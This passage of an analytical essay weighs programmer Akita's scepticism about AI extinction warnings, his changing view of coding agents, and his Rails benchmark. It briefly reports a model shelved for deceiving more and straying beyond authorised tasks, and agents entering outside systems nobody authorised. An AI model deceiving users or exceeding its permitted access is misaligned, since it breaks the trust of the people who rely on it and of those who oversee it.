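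The timing fits, but Akita offers no evidence that fear raised the price. Fear could just as easily lower it, since it can drive customers away and lead governments to regulate. His explanation is also too broad, because it treats a company as advertising whether it calls its product wonderful or deadly. Testing whether a warning is sincere requires a case in which the company loses something by giving it.

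Akita asks for "skin in the game" and applies this test to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about extinction. Reports praised Coxon for giving up shares in the company. Akita answers that Coxon had been there for four months and that shares begin to vest only after six. If so, the sacrifice was smaller than it sounded, though Coxon still gave up the job and any shares that would have vested later.

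The marketing explanation fits Hinton and Bengio less well. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Bengio has no commercial model to sell, though he runs a nonprofit that works on safer AI and needs donors, so he isn't entirely disinterested. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which tells those companies' most careful employees to resign and so is unlikely to be marketing for them.

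In September 2026, OpenAI itself gave up a planned October release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment. It reportedly deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. The delay was short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Still, while calling a model "too powerful to release" might impress investors, deceiving users and exceeding instructions are serious defects in a product that companies are supposed to trust with their work.

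Akita draws a parallel with the millennium bug, on which the world spent around $300 billion for fear of a collapse that "simply did not happen". Many old programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900, and much of the money paid for people to find and correct them. Some of it was surely wasted, because countries that prepared less also had few serious failures. But the repairs may have prevented a collapse, so its absence is poor evidence that the warning was false.

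The Brazilian neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis also speaks of marketing by fear. But Nicolelis sees little use in AI, while Akita works with it every day and objects mainly to how companies sell it.

### "It needs hands"

Akita also has a practical objection to the extinction warnings. He argues that software has no arms and no missile button, so it can do harm in the physical world only if a person gives it "hands" by connecting it to a weapon, a power grid or a bank account. If something goes wrong, he adds, somebody can pull the plug.

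The first half of this is sound engineering. An agent that can only read a folder can't empty a bank account, and limiting a program's access is among the oldest safeguards in computing. But people are already giving agents more access, because they are of little use without it. A coding agent runs commands on its owner's computer, often with the owner's passwords within reach. In 2026 AI agents also entered outside systems that nobody had authorised them to use. Akita replies that human mistakes let them in. That is true, but it weakens his argument, because the safeguard depends on people not making mistakes, and they will keep making them.

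An agent that can write a persuasive message or pay an invoice can also get a person to do what it cannot do itself, as online fraudsters do daily without meeting their victims. Switching the agent off works if someone notices the problem in time and its users can manage without it, which becomes harder once a hospital or a payment network relies on it.

None of this requires a conscious machine. Akita writes that any idiotic script will do damage if someone gives it root access, meaning full control of a computer. Hinton and Bengio could agree. They worry about a much more capable program that pursues the wrong goal, whether or not it is conscious. Many steps separate an agent entering the wrong computer from the death of everyone, and the people who forecast extinction have yet to show that anything would cause an AI to take them all.

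## Did Akita's position change as models and coding agents improved?

Early in 2026, some of Akita's followers accused him of changing sides. In May 2025 he had called vibe coding, having an AI write software from plain-language requests, "enormous nonsense". By February 2026 he was publishing one Claude-written program after another. Akita answered that he had never been against AI. He had used the tools all along, and his opinion about AGI was the same as before, but his claims about what the tools could do had changed a great deal.

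### 2023 to May 2025: more rejected than accepted

Akita dates his use of AI for programming to early 2023. That June, he ran Vicuna, an open model with 30 billion parameters, at home for the video on how ChatGPT works. Late that year, he tackled Rinha de Backend, a Brazilian contest for server programs, in 16 programming languages in 16 days, and he implies that he used AI to do it.

Akita's harshest verdicts date from the spring of 2025. He had left the code of Tiny Qwen CLI, his small teaching program, untidy on purpose, and he asked the leading models to reorganise it and write unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single functions. The program had five files, the largest with 400-odd lines. No model wrote tests that worked the first time. They changed code he hadn't asked them to touch, repeated mistakes he had already pointed out, and sometimes deleted parts of files. Google's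 Gemini 2.5 completed the job once, but when Akita reset everything and gave it the same files and prompts, it broke the main program. On 1 May he wrote that repeating a test changed the ranking of the models, and that he rejected more of their code than he accepted. He also advised leaving reasoning mode off by default, because it used up tokens and seldom helped.

His next post described how Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on a program in Zig, a young language that still changes between versions. On 2 May Akita published "LLMs are LOOT BOXES!", named after the video-game boxes that players pay for before they know what is inside. Later that month he tried to train two Qwen models on the new version of Zig. The smaller model's output began to include the claim that it knew the new version, but still contained made-up details. The larger one, on a rented data-centre card, produced no usable code.

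Akita ran these tests more than once, which few people posting about AI did at the time, but the forecast he drew from them was weak. He anticipated the objection that progress was exponential and next year's models would be perfect. He replied that they wouldn't be, because the field was at or near the top of an S-curve, where each improvement takes more resources and adds less. Models still aren't perfect, but over the next year they changed how he worked.

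### February 2026: six days with Claude Code

The first sign of change came in January 2026, when Akita again tested a model on Zig. He used Claude Opus 4.5 with Crush, an open-source harness, to repair a Zig chat program. The model updated the obsolete calls, fixed a crash and delivered a working program for nearly $8.

In *Vibe Code*, Akita (2026) describes a newsletter system that he and Claude Code built between 10 and 15 February. He sends links to a chat bot, and the software writes commentary on them, mails the newsletter, updates a website and produces a podcast in an imitation of his voice. Claude Code made 201 commits, or saved sets of changes. The system basically worked after two days and about 50 commits. Moving it to live servers took another day, and testing, which he says every vibe coder skips, took three more. He had Claude Code and then OpenAI's Codex look for security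 holes several times, and he still found more himself afterwards. He concluded that "Vibe Code works, in part".

Four days later the newsletter had 274 commits and 1,323 automated tests, and Akita (2026) warned in *From Zero to Post-Production in 1 Week* that AI programming by itself is "a recipe for disaster". It had 335 commits by 1 March because, as Akita (2026) writes in *Software Is Never 'Done'*, finished software doesn't exist.

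Some of the confusion about Akita's views comes from the term "vibe coding", which Fowler (2026) defines in *Vibe Coding* as building software by prompting an LLM without looking at the code. Akita rejected that practice in 2025 and still does. He jokingly calls his own method "Agile Vibe Coding", but it involves planning, reviewing and testing everything. In 2025 he also criticized the models themselves, because even as an experienced programmer correcting them at every turn, he could not get them to tidy five files reliably. Nine months later, he used LLMs to build a live system in a week.

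Akita replied to his accusers on 24 February. He said he had never denied that the models were useful, and his post of 1 May 2025 supports this, calling them "extremely useful" in the same sentence that says none of them satisfied him. He maintained that "AGI is not achievable" and insisted that everything he had said on the podcasts still held, but that his readers had drawn the wrong conclusions. He also made a large concession in the February reply. Until 2025, he wrote, the models made too many errors for him to recommend them to amateurs for daily use. In 2026, he wrote, they succeed more often than they fail, enough for him to stop checking every step. He added that Claude and Codex write the tests and documentation that he spent years begging human colleagues for.

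### May to November 2026: all of the code

In *Wrapping Up My AI Marathon*, Akita (2026) reports over 500 hours of work with coding agents since February, across 24 repositories and almost half a million lines of code and documentation. He had set out to learn whether one can use the newest models to write code 100% of the time, and he concluded that one can.

He also rated 18 of the projects out of 10 for stability and usability. Five got a 7 or an 8, and nine got 4 or less, including one he had never run. The low ratings are weak evidence about the models, because he lost interest in most of these projects and reviewed only two or three of them properly. But they do limit what the marathon can prove. It shows that a senior programmer can stop typing code, which was the question, but not that the resulting software is good. Akita estimates that his own productivity rose five times, or ten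 with "slop" (careless AI output) included. The models performed best with Ruby on Rails, his specialty. They did poorly with Flutter, a toolkit for phone apps that he had expected to go smoothly because it is popular.

By September Akita was writing that the most capable models available make fewer mistakes than most human developers, and that the only real excuse left for holding back a release was one's own bureaucratic review process. In February he had told companies that a senior must review every piece of generated code, and in May that review has to happen commit by commit. In the September post he attacks slow procedure and doesn't tell anyone to stop reviewing, but his emphasis has clearly shifted. His evidence is the output of his own projects, but comparing models with most human developers would require counting the errors of both on the same work.

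In October Akita published the essay "LLMs + Agents = competent enough" and the free book. Agents drafted the book's chapters in parallel from 131 of the year's posts, and the fact-check turned up mistakes in the posts themselves. In November he described a framework for modernising old racing games, for which agents run the games and work out why they crash.

| Judgement | Spring 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
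| Reliability | He rejects more than he accepts | More hits than misses (February); fewer errors than most developers (September) |
| How much to delegate | Small, local changes | All of the coding, with planning and tests |
| Who can use the tools | Someone able to catch and fix the errors | Amateurs get better results, but live systems still need an experienced reviewer |
| The architecture | At or near the top of its S-curve | Near its ceiling |
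| AGI | Impossible without a new discovery | Unchanged |

### Only the bad programmers?

Akita's forecast for his own profession has been fairly steady. In May 2025 he expected AI to replace programmers who copy, paste and repeat. In February 2026 he said it would replace "only the bad ones", and that programmers like him would always exist.

He also wrote in 2025 that a company that once filled a building with programmers would in future need only one good one with AI tools. It is hard to believe both claims. If one person can do the work of a whole building, some competent programmers will lose their jobs unless cheaper software creates enough new work for them. That may happen, but Akita doesn't make his forecast conditional on it, as he should. "Bad" is also vague, since one can always apply it afterwards to whoever lost the job.

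Akita draws on the foundations of computing to argue that there is a part AI will never do. He says no equation can take any program and guarantee that it has no bugs. This is correct as a statement about all possible programs, but the limit applies equally to human reviewers, and it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Akita wrote about the result and noted that verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system, had taken 20 person-years.

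His more practical argument is that somebody must decide what to build and notice when the result is wrong. This describes how he worked in 2026 well. Saying that these tasks will always need a human is a forecast, and his 2025 forecasts about what models couldn't do soon became outdated.

### What Akita's benchmark measures

Since April 2026 Akita has been testing models on a job he knows well, building a Rails chat application that talks to an LLM through a library called RubyLLM. Careless models invent functions that the library doesn't have. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open model, invented the library's entire interface and scored 43 out of 100. In July Akita made the test harder by adding two phases, in which the model checks that everything runs and then reviews its own work, with marks for honesty. The September version, which he calls v4, uses a Rails application that he sabotaged with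 real, publicly catalogued security flaws, and ranks models by how vigilant they are. It cost him more than $4,000 in nine days.

This is a more realistic test than the factorial functions he mocked in 2025. In the *LLM Benchmarks* post of 22 August, Akita (2026) says that it measures easy web programming and does not measure, say, the ability to write operating system drivers. The scores are also quite noisy. When he audited the work of GPT 5.6 Sol a second time in July, its score dropped from 92 to 85. That 7-point drop is larger than the 6-point range that contains 21 models in the August table.

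That matters for Akita's October conclusion that LLMs have "converged". A test easy enough for 21 models to score at least 90 will give them similar scores whether or not they are equally capable. Akita gives a similar warning himself, saying that close scores show only that models are close on this test.

### Did the harness make the leap?

Akita's October essay argues that the transformer is near its ceiling. It attributes what everyone felt as a leap in 2025 and 2026 to the harness, with its tools, long sessions and efficient reuse of earlier text, rather than to "a base intelligence orders of magnitude larger". In August, he had dismissed "harness engineering" as a label for selling courses and consulting hours (Akita, 2026, *Hot Take*). The two opinions are compatible, since a well-built tool may be valuable even if lessons in its theory are not.

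His best evidence comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 69 in OpenCode, an open-source harness, and 89 in Claude Code, which he had reconfigured to send its requests to DeepSeek. In *LLM Benchmarks*, Akita (2026) attributes the difference to the harness alone.

A bug in OpenCode complicates the comparison. It discarded the model's reasoning text between turns, which made DeepSeek's service reject the next request. OpenCode then switched to Claude Opus 4.7 without notice, so Akita says the 69 "reflects mixed authorship". Much of the gain may therefore come from fixing the connection. Akita also ran DeepSeek twice in Claude Code. It scored 84 alone and 89 with a second model available as a helper, though it never used the helper. He suspects that having a helper available led DeepSeek to plan better, but with only one run of each setup, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

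Two other details suggest that the harness doesn't explain all of the improvement. Claude Code filled in missing documentation and configuration, but the application still mishandled multi-turn conversations, as it had in OpenCode. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97 in OpenCode but did much worse in Claude Code, where it called a function that doesn't exist. So a harness can make a large difference, but whether it helps or hurts, and by how much, depends on the model.

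In August, Akita ran newer versions of both DeepSeek V4 models in OpenCode. Within weeks, Flash's score had risen from 80 to 90 and Pro's from 82 to 91. OpenCode had also fixed its bug by then, so it's unclear how much of Pro's gain came from the model. Flash improved partly by getting small things right, such as naming a current model instead of one three generations old, which seems more likely to come from the model itself.

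The model Akita trained at home is the clearest evidence against a strong version of his thesis. It has 337 million parameters and could write simple functions, but it still failed every task inside a repository when he connected it to OpenCode, the harness with which DeepSeek scored 90. That failure is unsurprising for so small a model. It shows that a harness needs a capable model, but not how much the harness adds to one.

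Other observers divide the credit differently. Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* calls the harness a critical component of the agents that began finishing hours-long tasks in late 2025. In The Dynamic Rubyist's *My Robot Year*, a Ruby developer credits the models, which he says hit a tipping point that autumn. Anthropic had offered Claude Code since February 2025, months before that point, which somewhat favours crediting the models, although the program itself kept improving. The two contributions are also hard to separate, because a harness can run a search only if the model requests one at the right moment. Akita lists tool calling among the things the harness brought, but in February he had explained that companies train their coding models to call tools.

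Akita's "competent enough" claim is better supported. In October, a Qwen model that uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token scored 91 on v4 while running on a graphics card in his own computer. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel also mentions many reports that open models in a good harness approach the best closed models of late 2025. So a lot of everyday programming doesn't need the largest model. But the small Qwen model does what no model of any size could do for Akita in May 2025, so it is a better model, and it is still a transformer.

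### How high is the ceiling?

Akita supported his S-curve claim with the history of image recognition. AlexNet reached 84.7% accuracy on the ImageNet test in 2012, he wrote, and after 2018 the figure settled at around 85 to 88%. These figures aren't comparable. The first is "top-5" accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, while the later ones are "top-1", which counts only the first guess. AlexNet's top-1 score was far lower, so the comparison hides much of the improvement. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, so its curve must eventually flatten even if the technology keeps improving.

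In February 2026 he added that the useful training text had run out, and he wondered how far companies could take GPT-6 or Sonnet 5 on what was left, mainly their own chats and synthetic data. He classed reasoning as an optimisation because it doesn't change the transformer. That is accurate, but we can't tell from an unchanged design how much training can still improve it. Both models he named came out within the year, and by September he rated frontier models above most developers.

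Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, four months after Akita had declared the architecture's limit a certainty. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Agents built on transformers were therefore far from any limit the architecture has in the middle of 2025.

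The index can't divide the credit, because every score belongs to a model and a harness together and both changed in between. Nor does a sixteenfold rise mean a sixteenfold rise in intelligence. Suppose that a project has 50 steps, that each succeeds independently with probability p, and that one failure spoils the whole:

chance of finishing the project = p⁵⁰

At p = 0.93 the agent finishes about 2.7% of its projects, and at p = 0.98 about 36%. Real projects aren't this tidy, but the calculation shows how a modest gain in reliability can look like a much larger improvement. A harness that runs tests and sends the errors back could supply part of that gain. To that extent the calculation supports Akita, but it also counts against his February prediction that later models would be a bit faster and make "a few less errors", which he seemed to think would change little.

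In the November results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21%, half as much as Fable 5.2. The same company makes both models and the harness it sells with them, which suggests that the gap comes from the model rather than the harness. Confirming this would require changing only the model while keeping the harness fixed, or the other way round. Akita put his five untidy files on GitHub in 2025, so anyone who can still get access to Gemini 2.5 could give it the same job in a 2026 harness.
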